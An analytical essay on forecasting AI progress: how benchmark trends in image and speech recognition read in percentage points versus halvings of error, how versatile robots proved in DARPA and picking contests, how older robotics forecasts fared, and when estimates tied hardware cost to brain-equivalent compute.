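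Davis's comparison over the longest period was of programs that extract facts from news stories. FRUMP, which one graduate student wrote in 1979, used no machine learning and got about 40 percent of the facts right. About 35 years later, after at least two decades of intensive study, programs scored around 65 percent. Davis acknowledged that the two scores came from tests that aren't comparable. He relied on his impressions of the field and had never tracked scores systematically.

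Roger Moore, a speech researcher at the University of Sheffield, thought in 2012 that transcription of conversation was approaching a limit at an error rate of 20 to 50 percent. The blogger srconstantin (2017), in *performance trends in ai*, also describes conversational speech recognition as levelling off with far more than 10 percent of words wrong, but only until 2011, when researchers combined deep neural networks with the older statistical methods and error rates dropped abruptly. On that account, error rates had already started to fall when Moore described the limit.

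### The 2012 result and LeCun's explanation

The best-known break came in October 2012, when Hinton's group won the ImageNet contest. Yann LeCun, who had developed the type of network they used, wrote in a 2013 email that they got 15 percent error "when everyone else gets 25%". That version of their program had trained on extra photographs; the error without them was 16.4 percent. The table gives the winning top-5 error for each year, without outside training data. The last column gives each year's gain in halvings of the error, log₂(old error / new error).

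| Year | Top-5 error | Fall in percentage points | Halvings of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | | |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 2.4 | 0.13 |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 9.4 | 0.65 |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 4.7 | 0.49 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 5.0 | 0.80 |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 3.1 | 0.90 |

LeCun thought the method was not new and called it "my good old convolutional net", a neural network that checks every part of a picture for the same small patterns. The winners trained it by backpropagation, an established procedure that repeatedly adjusts the network's connections to reduce its mistakes. By his account, they succeeded because they had made it run extremely efficiently on GPUs. They could train a network on a large set of photographs in about a week on one machine, and they spent eight months trying different tricks and settings.

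LeCun had an interest in crediting the old method, since it was his. But if he was right, the jump was algorithmic progress only in a loose sense, because the idea had been available for years and cheap parallel hardware and a big enough dataset made it work. This fits Hanson's suggestion that researchers have plenty of ideas but lack the computing power to find out which are good. Someone tracking only accuracy scores would also have had little chance of predicting the jump, because the scores of the leading methods gave no information about a neglected one.

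Davis knew about Hinton's success when he wrote his email, and cited it as an example of the startling improvements that do sometimes occur. Progress on ImageNet continued afterwards. Had it stalled again, this one improvement would have been compatible with a plateau. The same approach, with larger and better-designed networks, won every year from 2012 to 2015 and almost eliminated the remaining errors. Andrej Karpathy, then a graduate student at Stanford, practised the task and got 5.1 percent of 1,500 photographs wrong. By 2015 the best program had a lower error rate, but Karpathy is only one person, and the categories included more than a hundred breeds of dog, at which a computer has an advantage over most people.

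### Percentage points or halvings

The last two columns of the ImageNet table give opposite impressions of progress after 2012, though they describe the same results. Progress in percentage points peaked in 2012 and had fallen to a third of that rate by 2015, whereas the error rate was halving fastest in 2015.

Gains in percentage points must shrink as a program approaches perfection, since it can't remove more errors than it has left. A program that halves its error every year from 32 percent gains 16 points, then 8, then 4, which looks like steeply diminishing returns even though it improves by the same factor each year. In *more on progress in image recognition* (2017), srconstantin therefore plotted the logarithm of the error for six collections of test images. Performance improved steadily on all of them except perhaps MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and some of the trends were clearly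 straight lines.

Since the conclusion depends on the measure, as it did for chess, Grace suggested choosing a measure that reflects what people care about. In translation, one more percentage point of accuracy probably adds more usefulness when a program is 90 percent accurate than when it is 30 percent accurate. A rough calculation for transcription supports this. If mistakes fall at random, a program that gets 80 percent of words right will get a ten-word sentence completely right 11 percent of the time. That rises to 35 percent of the time at 90 percent word accuracy, and to 90 percent at 99 percent word accuracy. For someone who wants sentences they don't have to correct, the improvement from 90 to 99 percent word accuracy is therefore more than twice as useful as the improvement from 80 to 90 percent.

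The choice of scale can also make progress look faster than it was. In 2012 a team at Google reported 15.8 percent accuracy on a version of ImageNet with 20,000 categories, and called this a 70 percent relative improvement. That implies an earlier accuracy of about 9.3 percent, so the error rate fell from about 90.7 to 84.2 percent, which is about a tenth of a halving.

Some series look slow even when progress is measured in halvings of the error rate. Parsing error fell from 10 percent in 1992 to 6.8 percent in 2008, a little over half a halving in 16 years. Davis's view holds for parsing in that period on either scale, as far as the figures can be compared. On MNIST, error fell to 0.4 percent within five years, then took about fifteen more to reach 0.21 percent.

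MNIST also shows a weakness of the logarithmic scale, which suits errors that can keep shrinking towards zero. The test has 10,000 digits, so an error of 0.21 percent is 21 digits, and some are so badly written that people disagree about what they are. Programs cannot keep halving the error when part of it comes from ambiguous examples or wrong labels. The line then flattens because of the test's limits, so forecasters cannot treat the flattening as evidence about the technology.

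The logarithmic scale would have given a worse forecast in 2011. Extending the ImageNet gain of 2010–2011 in percentage points would have put programs at Karpathy's 5.1 percent in about 2020, and extending it in halvings of the error rate would have put them there in about 2029. They reached it in 2015. Two years of data are a weak basis for any trend, but the example shows that the scale on which later progress looks steadiest can also give the worst forecast.

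### Ten million hours of speech

In *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Moore (2003) asked how much recorded speech a program would need to train on to transcribe as well as a person. Moore used data from Lamel, Gauvain and Adda, who had trained programs on increasing amounts of broadcast news. In one series of experiments, another program had produced the training transcripts.

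| Hours of speech | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 26.4% |
| 17 | 25.2% |
| 28 | 24.3% |
| 76 | 22.4% |
| 140 | 21.0% |

The error falls by about 4.3 percentage points for every tenfold increase in data. Removing the remaining 21 points at that rate would take nearly five more tenfold increases, or about 10 million hours of data. Moore estimated 3 to 10 million hours from this study and 600,000 to 800,000 from a later one.

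He compared these amounts with what people hear. He roughly estimated that a ten-year-old has heard about 10,000 hours of speech and an 80-year-old about 150,000, so the programs would need 4 to 70 lifetimes of speech. With as much speech as a ten-year-old has heard, the programs would still get 10 to 20 percent of words wrong. He concluded that more data alone would not be enough, and that researchers needed methods that learned more from each hour. Grace reports the extrapolation without this conclusion, which makes it look like a prediction that enough data would bring the error to zero.

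The straight line was doubtful even on Moore's own figures. In the later study's series with human transcripts, going from 12 minutes of speech to an hour cut the error by about 20 points, from 53.1 to 33.3 percent. Going from 33 hours to 123, a nearly fourfold increase, cut it by only 2.7 points, from 20.7 to 18.0 percent. The forecast again depends on whether progress is measured in percentage points or halvings. A line through the last part of the series reaches zero at roughly 800,000 hours. But if each fourfold increase removes the same share of the remaining errors instead of the same number of points, the error at 800,000 hours would still be about 7 percent, which is worse than a human transcriber's.

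Accuracy depended on the amount of training text as well as the hours of speech. Lamel and colleagues trained a program with 135 hours of speech and over a billion words of text, from which it learned which words tend to follow one another. Its error was 23.4 percent. With the same speech but only 1.8 million words of text, the error was 37.4 percent.

Later systems supported Moore's conclusion much better than they fit his line. In 2017 IBM reached 5.5 percent error on telephone conversations after training on about 2,000 hours of speech. On Moore's line for human transcripts, error with that much data would be about 12 percent, even for news broadcasts, which are easier to transcribe. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, trained on 680,000 hours of speech, an amount within the lower of Moore's two ranges. Whisper still got a few percent of words wrong in clear recordings of people reading aloud,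 and more in conversation.

### Did programs match human transcribers?

Moore's limit of 20 to 50 percent did not last. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, a paper with IBM, Lim, Roomi and Hall (2017) report that error rates on Switchboard fell from 14 percent "just a few years ago" to 8.0, 6.6 and then 5.8 percent. Switchboard is a set of recorded telephone calls between strangers on assigned topics. Moore had changed his mind by January 2015, when he told an audience in *Beyond Siri* (2015) that speech recognition was "effectively a solved problem". Davis later accepted that his remark about plateaus had not held up, although he expected other arguments in the same article to last for years or decades.

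It was harder to tell whether programs had caught up with people, because nobody had measured people carefully. The usual figure for human error on Switchboard was 4 percent. Microsoft's *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016) traced it to a "personal communication" with no published data behind it. The Microsoft researchers had professional transcribers do the test and reported that their program was slightly better. Lim and colleagues then measured human performance independently on the same calls and on CallHome, a set of more casual calls between friends and relatives.

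| Word error rate | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| People, measured by Microsoft | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's program, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| People, measured for IBM | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's program, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

On Switchboard, Microsoft's and IBM's measurements of human error differ by less than a percentage point, but that is enough to reverse the conclusion about whether machines had matched people. On CallHome they differ by 4.5 points. IBM's program made fewer mistakes there than people did by Microsoft's measurement, but about 50% more by IBM's own. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017) acknowledges that human error is a "moving target". It explains that Microsoft had used the same transcription process as for its everyday production data, so the company had compared its program with ordinary professional work rather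 than the best people can do.

Programs have since reached an error rate of 4.3 percent on Switchboard, lower than all of these human figures. But most of the speakers in that test also appear in the standard training data, so the result is weaker evidence of how well a program would transcribe speakers who are not in its training data.

For a forecaster, the speed of the change matters more than the dispute over one or two percentage points. In 2012 an expert could reasonably think that programs would keep getting at least one word in five wrong, and within five years people were arguing about whether programs had matched professionals.

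### Speech outside the tests

The Switchboard result is weak evidence about other kinds of speech. *Human and Automatic Speech Recognition Performance on German Oral History Interviews* (2022) criticizes people outside the field for treating 5.1 to 5.9 percent as a general human error rate, when it applied only to one set of calls. The older estimate for people transcribing sentences read aloud from a newspaper was about 1 percent. In oral history interviews, where the recordings are often poor and speakers hesitate, laugh or cry, programs still had comparatively high error rates in 2022, five years after the claims of parity.

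Estimates of human error in transcribing speech still differed in 2025. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) puts it "as low as 5.8%" for both read and spontaneous speech. Other studies use this figure as their benchmark, although measurements for newspaper sentences and for Switchboard are lower. The paper also points out that read speech can be checked against the text, while the only reference for conversation is what a transcriber thinks they heard, without the background the speakers share. Accents and unfamiliar pronunciation may make the transcriber even less reliable. A program's measured error on such recordings therefore includes some of the transcriber's mistakes, which a better program can't remove.

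The English telephone tests also did not measure how many languages the programs could handle, so a forecaster who followed only those tests would have seen the error shrink without learning of this limit. Harper pointed out in 2011 that the world has more than 7,000 languages, about 330 of them with over a million speakers, and that researchers had studied only a few. Most systems had been developed for fairly clean English and did much worse in other languages and in real surroundings. Adapting one to a new language took months or years.

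Moore called speech recognition solved, but added that working out why someone had said something, and what to do about it, was still an open problem. Word error rate measures only the accuracy of the transcript, so a system could score perfectly without solving this harder problem.

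## What robots could do, and across how many tasks

Forecasters had no standard measure of a robot's versatility comparable to the word error rate in speech recognition, so they relied instead on competitions, demonstrations of a single task, experts' roadmaps, and comparisons between what robots had done and what jobs require. Hanson questioned specialists, including the grasping researcher Aaron Dollar, who gave him estimates of progress but no test results.

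### Why one success predicts little

If a person can do one task, we can usually guess what else they can do. Someone who drives a car with a manual gearbox can almost certainly drive an automatic. Rodney Brooks (2017), a roboticist and former director of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, thought people often mispredict AI because they reason about machines in the same way. They see a robot perform a task and assume it has the general competence a person would need to do it. But a robot that can pick up a bottle of glue may not be able to pick up a spark plug if its gripper and vision software only suit the bottle.

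Engineers can also make a robot succeed by arranging its surroundings. A welding robot in a car factory rarely misses because each car body arrives in the same position. Competition organisers simplify the task too, for example by telling teams beforehand which objects the robot will encounter. A robot's score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the organisers fixed in advance.

### Driverless races in the desert and on streets

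DARPA, the US military's research agency, wanted driverless vehicles that could cross the kind of terrain American forces met overseas. It offered $1 million for the fastest vehicle to complete a 142-mile desert route in under ten hours without human control (DARPA 2004). Fifteen vehicles attempted the route on 13 March 2004. The best travelled about seven miles, according to DARPA's report to Congress.

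The agency doubled the prize and tried again on 8 October 2005, over 132 miles. Five of the 23 vehicles finished. According to DARPA, a team from Stanford University won in 6 hours and 53 minutes, averaging 19 miles per hour. Three more vehicles arrived within the next 37 minutes, and the fifth took almost 13 hours.

The nineteenfold rise in distance covered over 19 months is a poor basis for a trend. The course was only 132 miles long, so no vehicle could have gone further. A vehicle that gets stuck at mile seven may also need only a small repair to reach mile 50. DARPA had also made the task easier by giving each team a list of GPS points to follow and keeping other traffic away.

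The third race, in November 2007, took place on the streets of a disused air base in California. Vehicles had six hours to cover about 60 miles while obeying traffic rules and dealing with human drivers and each other. Six of the 11 finalists finished, and Carnegie Mellon University's car won in 4 hours and 10 minutes. DARPA still left out pedestrians and traffic lights. Over the three races, robots became able to handle a wider range of surroundings, so they grew more versatile, but only at the single task of driving.

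### A towel in 25 minutes

In 2010 Jeremy Maitin-Shepard, Pieter Abbeel and colleagues at Berkeley programmed a two-armed robot to fold towels it had never seen before. The robot picked up a crumpled towel, turned it in front of its cameras until it found the corners, then folded it and put it on a stack. It succeeded in all 50 trials with single towels, taking about 25 minutes on average.

The success rate and the time are weak evidence of versatility. The program worked by finding corners, so a perfect record with towels did not mean that the robot could fold a shirt.

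### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

DARPA's next contest covered more kinds of work. Each team sent a robot into a mock disaster site while its operators stayed at a distance. At the trials in December 2013, the robots had to drive a vehicle, cross rough ground, climb a ladder, clear debris, open doors, cut through a wall, close valves and connect a hose. According to IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Robotics Challenge Trials*, each task was worth up to four points and had a 30-minute limit.

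The Japanese company SCHAFT won with 27 of the 32 points. Gill Pratt, who ran the challenge, had said he would be thrilled if one team got half the points, and DARPA (2013) reported that four did. The 16 scores listed by Vision Systems Design average just under 10 points, and three teams got none.

Success at one task implied little about the others. Team THOR won the award for closing valves but finished with 8 points out of 32, and WRECS won the award for driving but finished with 11.

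At the finals in June 2015, robots had to do all eight tasks in a single run. Andra Keay, who heads an industry group for robotics companies, compared the two events in Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy* (2015).

| | Trials, December 2013 | Finals, June 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | 30 minutes per task | One hour for all eight |
| Power | Through a tether | On board |
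| Link to operators | Constant | Poor for much of the course |
| Teams competing | 16 | 23 |
| Teams with any points | 13 | 19 |
| Teams with more than half the points | 3 | 10 |

A team from the South Korean university KAIST, which had scored only 8 points at the trials, won the finals. KAIST gives its time as 44 minutes and 28 seconds. The Florida institute IHMC took 50 minutes and 26 seconds, and Carnegie Mellon's Tartan Rescue took 55 minutes and 15 seconds. These were the only three teams to complete every task.

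More teams did well under harder conditions, which is good evidence of progress, but the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. In the second event, a completed task earned one point instead of up to four, and stairs replaced the ladder. Some teams entered only the second event. Keay also saw robots earn points by falling out of the car or through the door, because they landed across the task's finish line.

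### Falls and human control

Keay thought that more robots had failed at doors than at any other obstacle. The Robot Report noted that most of the falls in a popular video of the first day happened while robots were trying to stand or walk, and that a team received a ten-minute penalty if it asked for a reset.

To find out why the robots had failed, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, asked the teams for their own accounts and studied the videos. Most of the humanoid robots had fallen, and no two-legged robot that fell got up again. Only Tartan Rescue's robot, CHIMP, which could move on tracks, righted itself. Atkeson and colleagues found no evidence that any robot fell because it was moving too fast. Instead, they found several other kinds of failure:

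- Each of the top six teams made an operator error serious enough to cause a fall, a long delay or a failed task.
- One robot fell after misjudging the height of the ground by four centimetres.
- The winning team had trouble with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had practised with.
- Software bugs survived extensive testing on copies of the course, and one helped to cause a fall on the stairs.

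The robots shared control with their operators. Typically, a person marked a door handle or a valve in the camera images, and the robot measured it and carried out the movement. The robots balanced themselves and planned their own steps, which the operator could correct. Most teams wrote only one plan for each task, since they knew in advance what kind of vehicle, door handle and valve to expect.

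Before the finals, DARPA expected the robots to be about as competent as a two-year-old child and able to carry out commands such as "Close the valve" on their own. According to Atkeson and colleagues, no robot reached that level. Pratt had also hoped that the robots would work without tethers, fall less often and survive their falls. They did work without tethers, but many still needed people to rescue them.

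Atkeson's own team showed that slow, careful work could avoid this. According to ASME's *5 Lessons from the DARPA Robotics Challenge*, it was the only team to attempt every task without a fall or a reset, and it scored 14 of 16 points over two days. Its first run finished about 30 seconds inside the one-hour limit. Atkeson and colleagues concluded that only their team and Tartan Rescue, of those that attempted everything, would have been useful on two real missions. Both robots came from Carnegie Mellon or its partnership with another university, so the authors had some interest in this judgement. The standard is still sensible, because nobody can walk into a radioactive building to pick up a fallen robot. They added that no robot at the finals could have coped with a real site such as the Fukushima nuclear plant.

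### Picking goods from a shelf

The 2015 Amazon Picking Challenge tested robots on a range of objects. According to *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (Correll, Bekris and colleagues, 2016), a robot had 20 minutes to take 12 items from a warehouse shelf with nobody controlling it. The organisers chose the items from a published list of 25 products, including a box of crackers, a rubber duck and a wire-mesh pencil cup that most sensors could not detect properly. The robot received a computer file listing which items were in which bin.

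A robot earned 10 to 20 points for removing a correct item, depending on how many other items were in the bin, and up to 3 more if the item was difficult. It lost 12 points for removing the wrong item, 5 for damaging an item and 3 for dropping one. The maximum score was 190.

| Team | Score | Correct items | Wrong items |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBO (Technical University of Berlin) | 148 | 10 | 1 |
| MIT | 88 | 7 | 0 |
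| Grizzly | 35 | 3 | 1 |
| All 26 teams together | | 36 | 7 |

The 26 teams picked about 12 percent of the 312 items they could have picked between them, and the top two teams accounted for almost half of the items picked. Thirteen teams scored zero or less, or never attempted the task. Correll and colleagues estimated that a person picks about 400 items an hour in a harder version of the task, whereas the winning robot picked about 30 an hour.

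Success depended heavily on the object and its position. Robots picked up the glue bottle seven times, mainly because it usually stood upright and alone in its bin. They picked up the spark plug only once, although every shelf layout included one. Small variations in the products also mattered. Some of the rubber ducks came in a plastic bag, which greatly affected how well robots could see them. The organisers let each team choose the version it preferred, which would not be possible in a warehouse.

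The later contests show that a winner's score can mislead when the test changes. The 2016 winner picked 9 of 12 items, one fewer than the winner in 2015, but from more cluttered bins. *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (2016) reports that the average picking score of the top ten teams rose by 38 percent. *Cartman* (2017) reports that one team picked every available item on its list in the 2017 final. The paper also compares the teams on grasp success, speed and error rate, and concludes that none of these measures reliably indicated which teams did well.

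### Forecasts of general-purpose robots

Moravec gave the most detailed early timetable. In the late 1990s, he expected four generations of "universal robots", about ten years apart, each with more computing power than the last and a new kind of ability.

| Generation | Expected around | Comparable animal | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2010 | Lizard | Finds its way around and runs programs for many different chores |
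| Second | 2020 | Mouse | Learns from success and failure |
| Third | 2030 | Monkey | Rehearses actions in a model of the world |
| Fourth | 2040 | Human | Reasons |

American roboticists wrote a national roadmap in 2009 and revised it in 2013, with goals for 5, 10 and 15 years ahead. In the 2013 edition, the goal for 2018 was cars that could drive themselves about as safely as a person in any modern town with clearly lit and marked roads. The goal for 2028 was robot hands with a nearly human sense of touch that could handle the objects factory workers use. The roboticists also wrote the roadmap to argue for research funding, which gave them a reason to make the goals look attainable.

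Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, compared robots to the personal computers of the early 1970s, which only enthusiasts bought. Slashdot's *Strong AI and the Imminent Revolution In Robotics* quotes him as expecting robots to spread through society in "one or two decades" from about 2012.

In 2014 Stuart Elliott, a researcher at the National Research Council, compared a decade of published results in AI and robotics with a US government database that rates the skills each occupation needs. He looked at language, reasoning, vision and movement, and concluded that over the next few decades machines might be able to replace people in about 80 percent of existing jobs.

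Elliott's method has the advantage of covering the whole economy, but a published result shows only that a machine did something once, usually in its makers' own laboratory. The database describes levels of skill with examples of human work. A person who can do one of these examples can do many similar things, but a robot that can do it may be able to do nothing else, which is the problem Brooks described. Many jobs also need several skills at once, and separate results do not show that one machine can combine them.

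### Did the achievements add up?

People drew opposite conclusions from the same events. Optimists thought robots had started from almost nothing and were improving fast. Keay quotes Pratt as expecting the challenge to bring forward advances that had been 10 to 15 years away. According to another Robohub article, the videos of falls were misleading because robots had done far more than in 2013, with less human control. Atkeson and colleagues expected dramatic improvement if the contests continued, and noted that driverless cars had reached public roads after three DARPA races.

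Driving is the best example for this view, since self-driving cars went from covering seven miles of desert to driving on streets with traffic in under four years. It also shows how long the remaining work can take. Brooks first saw a talk in 1987 about a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich, twenty years before the street race. Companies didn't carry paying passengers without a driver until more than a decade after the race.

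Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England, replied to Kurzweil in *Why robots will not be smarter than humans by 2029* (Robohub, 2014). He argued that human intelligence depends on having a body, so engineers would have to design a robot's body and mind together, and nobody knew how. The robot would also have to develop from something like an infant into an adult, which might take years. Faster computers would not solve these problems, he argued, because computing power, like the marble for a cathedral, is no use without a design. Above all, robots could not apply what they had learned to a completely different problem.

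Brooks argued more generally that progress in AI came from isolated breakthroughs, and that no law governs their timing. He also thought that even working machines take decades to spread because factories and households keep their old equipment; a car bought in 2017, for example, might still be on the road in 2040.

The disagreement is about whether abilities carry over from one task to the next. If they do, each new task should take less work to add than the last, and a long list of achievements would eventually amount to general competence. If every task needs its own engineering, a robot with a thousand skills would take roughly a thousand times as much work as a robot with one. The finals gave some support to each side. Teams used the same balance and walking software for several tasks, but most wrote a separate plan for each task and struggled when a detail changed. On the evidence available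 in 2015, I think Winfield and Brooks had the better case about versatility, though the optimists were right that performance on known tasks was rising quickly.

### Robots in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since tried to make abilities carry over from one task to another by training one neural network on many tasks, and often on several kinds of robot. These general-purpose models turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that, in its own tests, its model could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, which no robot at the 2015 finals could have done.

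The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, an open contest, came closer to measuring versatility, with 50 household tasks in a realistic simulation. The winning entry, which adapted Physical Intelligence's model, scored 26 percent, including partial credit for unfinished tasks. Even this result provides little evidence about performance on other tasks, because the organisers had supplied training demonstrations for all 50.

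Humanoid robots are much better at staying upright than they were in 2015. In August 2026 Robohub reported the first football match between two full teams of eleven humanoids. But football makes little use of the hands, and in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* Brooks still sees the least progress there. He predicts that the dexterity of deployed robots will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036, and that walking humanoids will be unsafe close to people unless engineers find new mechanical designs.

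In 2026, Brooks wrote that he knew of no laboratory robot that could find its way around almost any American home, with its stairs and clutter. He also had not seen a reliable demonstration of a robot helping an old person out of bed, washing them or helping them use the toilet. These are one expert's judgements, and he has commercial interests in the subject. One of his companies sells wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for some work. Another has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes, which also makes him well informed about households.

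Driverless taxis are the clearest success. Waymo, the market leader in the United States, operated in five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. Its own researchers reported in 2025 that in 56.7 million miles of driverless travel, its cars had fewer injury crashes than human drivers would be expected to have in the same areas.

Waymo's cars still need human help, though far less often than the robots at the 2015 finals did. According to Brooks, customer agents answer passengers' calls, remote staff can tell a car to ignore a traffic light that has lost power, and gig workers close doors that passengers have left open. He also says that Waymo stopped using freeways in May 2026 after safety incidents.

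In 2018 Brooks predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service that let passengers choose where to be picked up and dropped off before 2032. Waymo seems to have proved him wrong, but he does not count a service whose staff can intervene. Most passengers probably would. His other forecasts mostly give the earliest year something could happen, so slow progress makes them come true.

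### How the older forecasts turned out

With these results, most of the older forecasts can be marked.

| Forecast or goal | Due | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Congress: one third of US ground combat vehicles unmanned | 2015 | Missed by a wide margin |
| DARPA: robots with a two-year-old's competence | 2015 | Missed |
| Moravec: one robot for many chores | About 2010 | Missed; single-purpose cleaners sold in the millions |
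| Moravec: such robots also learn from experience | About 2020 | Missed as a product; achieved for some tasks in laboratories |
| 2013 roadmap: self-driving in any modern town | 2018 | Late; works in selected cities |
| 2013 roadmap: dexterous hands in factories | 2028 | Not yet due; Brooks expects no such hands by then |
| Norvig: robots throughout society | 2022–2032 | Missed at the early end; otherwise open |
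| Elliott: machines able to do about 80 percent of jobs | Next few decades | Open |

The first goal comes from a defence law for 2001, and even remote-controlled vehicles would have counted towards it.

Moravec's failed forecast is the most informative because he tied each generation of robots to an amount of computing power. He estimated that the first, lizard-level generation would need a few thousand MIPS. By 2010 a good desktop processor was well past that, but the robots he predicted had not appeared, so the delay was not due to a lack of computing power, at least not at the level he had estimated. The programs that later gave robots some ability to learn many tasks used far more computation than he had allowed for that generation, especially in training.

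Several of these forecasts failed in a similar way. Forecasters expected robots to handle any surroundings, but engineers succeeded first where they could limit the surroundings or keep a person available to help. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner works only on the floor, and a driverless taxi only in cities that its company has mapped.

### Does slow robotics count against early transformative AI?

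How much robotics matters to AI timelines depends first on which AI milestone is being forecast. Muehlhauser's strict version of human-level AI covers nearly every occupation, so it requires capable robots. An AI could meet Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI without them, for example by doing the tasks that earn most of the world's wages, because much highly paid work consists of reading, writing, calculating and talking.

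Robots' failures also provide little evidence about how soon a program might write software or prove theorems, because many of them were mechanical rather than failures of reasoning, which would be evidence about AI in general. Atkeson and colleagues describe motors that overheated, forearms that rarely worked at the same time, and a robot that ran for hours or at most days between breakdowns. They also describe weaknesses in perception and planning, which they blamed partly on a shortage of specialists, since companies working on driverless cars were hiring every student with those skills.

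Moravec argued in the 1980s that it was easier to make computers perform adult reasoning tasks than to give them the perception and movement skills of a one-year-old. If he was right, we should expect robots to lag behind other kinds of AI whether transformative AI is near or far. A shortage of training data is another reason to expect this lag. People had written an enormous amount of text that a language model could learn from, but nobody had recorded a comparable amount of robot movement.

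Brooks's 2017 essay shows that pessimism about robots was a poor guide to progress in software. He wrote that no program understood a page of code as well as a student does after a month of classes, and that a system able to label a photograph of people playing Frisbee could not say whether a person can eat a Frisbee. AI systems can now do both. His doubts about machines in homes and the speed of deployment have held up much better. Winfield's argument that intelligence needs a body has fared badly, since language models acquired a wide range of abilities without one.

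Slow progress in robotics could delay the effects of AI even if it is weak evidence about when capable AI will arrive, because new drugs need laboratory work and new chips need factories. Amdahl's formula for processors illustrates the limit. If thinking takes 60 percent of the time in a research project and physical work takes the other 40, an AI that made the thinking instantaneous would make the project only 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 times as fast. People could raise that limit by running more experiments at once or by using AI to choose better ones. But until robots could do the physical work, people would have to, and the number of people available would affect how quickly an AI without a body could transform the economy.

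## Forecasting AI by when computers would match the brain

Moravec dated his fourth generation of robots, the one with human abilities, by when cheap computers would match the brain. Brain-equivalence forecasts like his follow a simple formula:

year = t₀ + d × log₁₀(B × p / A) + s

B is the brain's computation in FLOPS, p is the price of one FLOPS for an hour in year t₀, and A is the hourly price somebody would pay for the whole machine. Computing gets ten times cheaper every d years, and s is the delay for software. The logarithm is the number of tenfold price cuts still needed.

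In *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, Grace (2015) put p at about 10⁻¹³ dollars and asked when matching the brain's computing power would cost no more than hiring a person at $100 an hour. The table applies her figures to two estimates of the brain's computing power and assumes no delay for software. It uses her price trend and a slower one that Epoch later estimated for GPUs.

| Brain's computation | Cost per hour in 2015 | Date if prices fall tenfold every 4 years | Date if they fall tenfold every 8.2 years |
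|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOPS | $1,000 | 2019 | 2023 |
| 10²² FLOPS | $1 billion | 2043 | 2072 |

The estimate of the brain's computing power affects the forecast date most. Choosing the higher estimate adds 24 years on the fast trend and 49 on the slow one. Switching to the slow trend adds 4 years with the lower estimate but 29 with the higher, because the higher estimate requires prices to fall further. If AI had to cost 10 cents an hour instead of $100, the date would be 12 years later on the fast trend and 25 on the slow one. A software delay pushes the date back by its own length, whatever the other inputs are.

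### Where the brain estimates come from

Moravec started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Scientists understand it unusually well, and robot vision programs do some of the same work. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second, and a program needs about 100 instructions for each detection:

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS

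The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he multiplied by 100,000 and got 100 million MIPS. Grace converted this to about 3 × 10¹³ FLOPS.

Moravec's figure works out to 1,000 instructions a second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He conceded that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He had in mind efficient programs that do the job of a group of about a thousand neurons without copying each one.

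Grace doubted whether the retina is typical of the brain, whether the vision programs reproduce everything the retina does, and whether the weight of nerve tissue is a good guide to how much the tissue computes.

Moravec thought that chess supported his estimate. By that estimate, Deep Blue had 1/30 of the brain's computing power when it beat Kasparov, and Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could use his brain for chess with 1/30 efficiency. Moravec had no separate measurement of that efficiency, so the agreement proves little. By 2003 Deep Junior was playing at about Kasparov's level with 15,000 MIPS, and by the same reasoning Kasparov's efficiency would be about 1/7,000.

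Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing speed from the number of connections between neurons. In his 2001 essay, he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, and most fire far less often. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he used a lower figure, 10¹⁶.

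Sandberg and Bostrom asked how much computing it would take to copy a brain, and their answer depended on how much detail the copy had to include. Grace used the three levels that participants in their workshop thought most plausible:

- At 10¹⁸ FLOPS, the copy tracks when each neuron fires and how strongly the neurons are connected.
- At 10²² FLOPS, it also tracks the electrical state of each part of each neuron.
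- At 10²⁵ FLOPS, it also tracks the concentrations of chemicals inside the cells.

These estimates differ by more than eleven powers of ten, partly because they are estimates of different things. Moravec estimated the computing power needed to do the brain's job, while Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to copy its chemistry, so the two figures are compatible. Moravec's quantity is more relevant to forecasters because an AI only needs to do the job. It is also harder to estimate, since nobody knows how much of the brain's activity an efficient program could leave out.

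AI Impacts later tried to avoid counting operations by comparing how quickly brains and computers move information around a network. It put the result at the equivalent of 1 to 34 × 10¹⁶ FLOPS, the lower end of which is close to Kurzweil's figure. Storage was a much smaller problem. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* puts the price of enough disk space to match the brain's memory at $300 to $3,000.

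### The dates that followed

Grace's 2015 calculation gave these dates for hardware that costs $100 an hour.

| Brain estimate | FLOPS | Cost per hour in 2015 | Reaches $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 3 × 10¹³ | $3 | About 2009 |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | 2019 |
| Emulation, firing of neurons | 10¹⁸ | $100,000 | 2027 |
| Emulation, electrical detail | 10²² | $1 billion | 2043 |
| Emulation, chemical detail | 10²⁵ | $1 trillion | 2055 |

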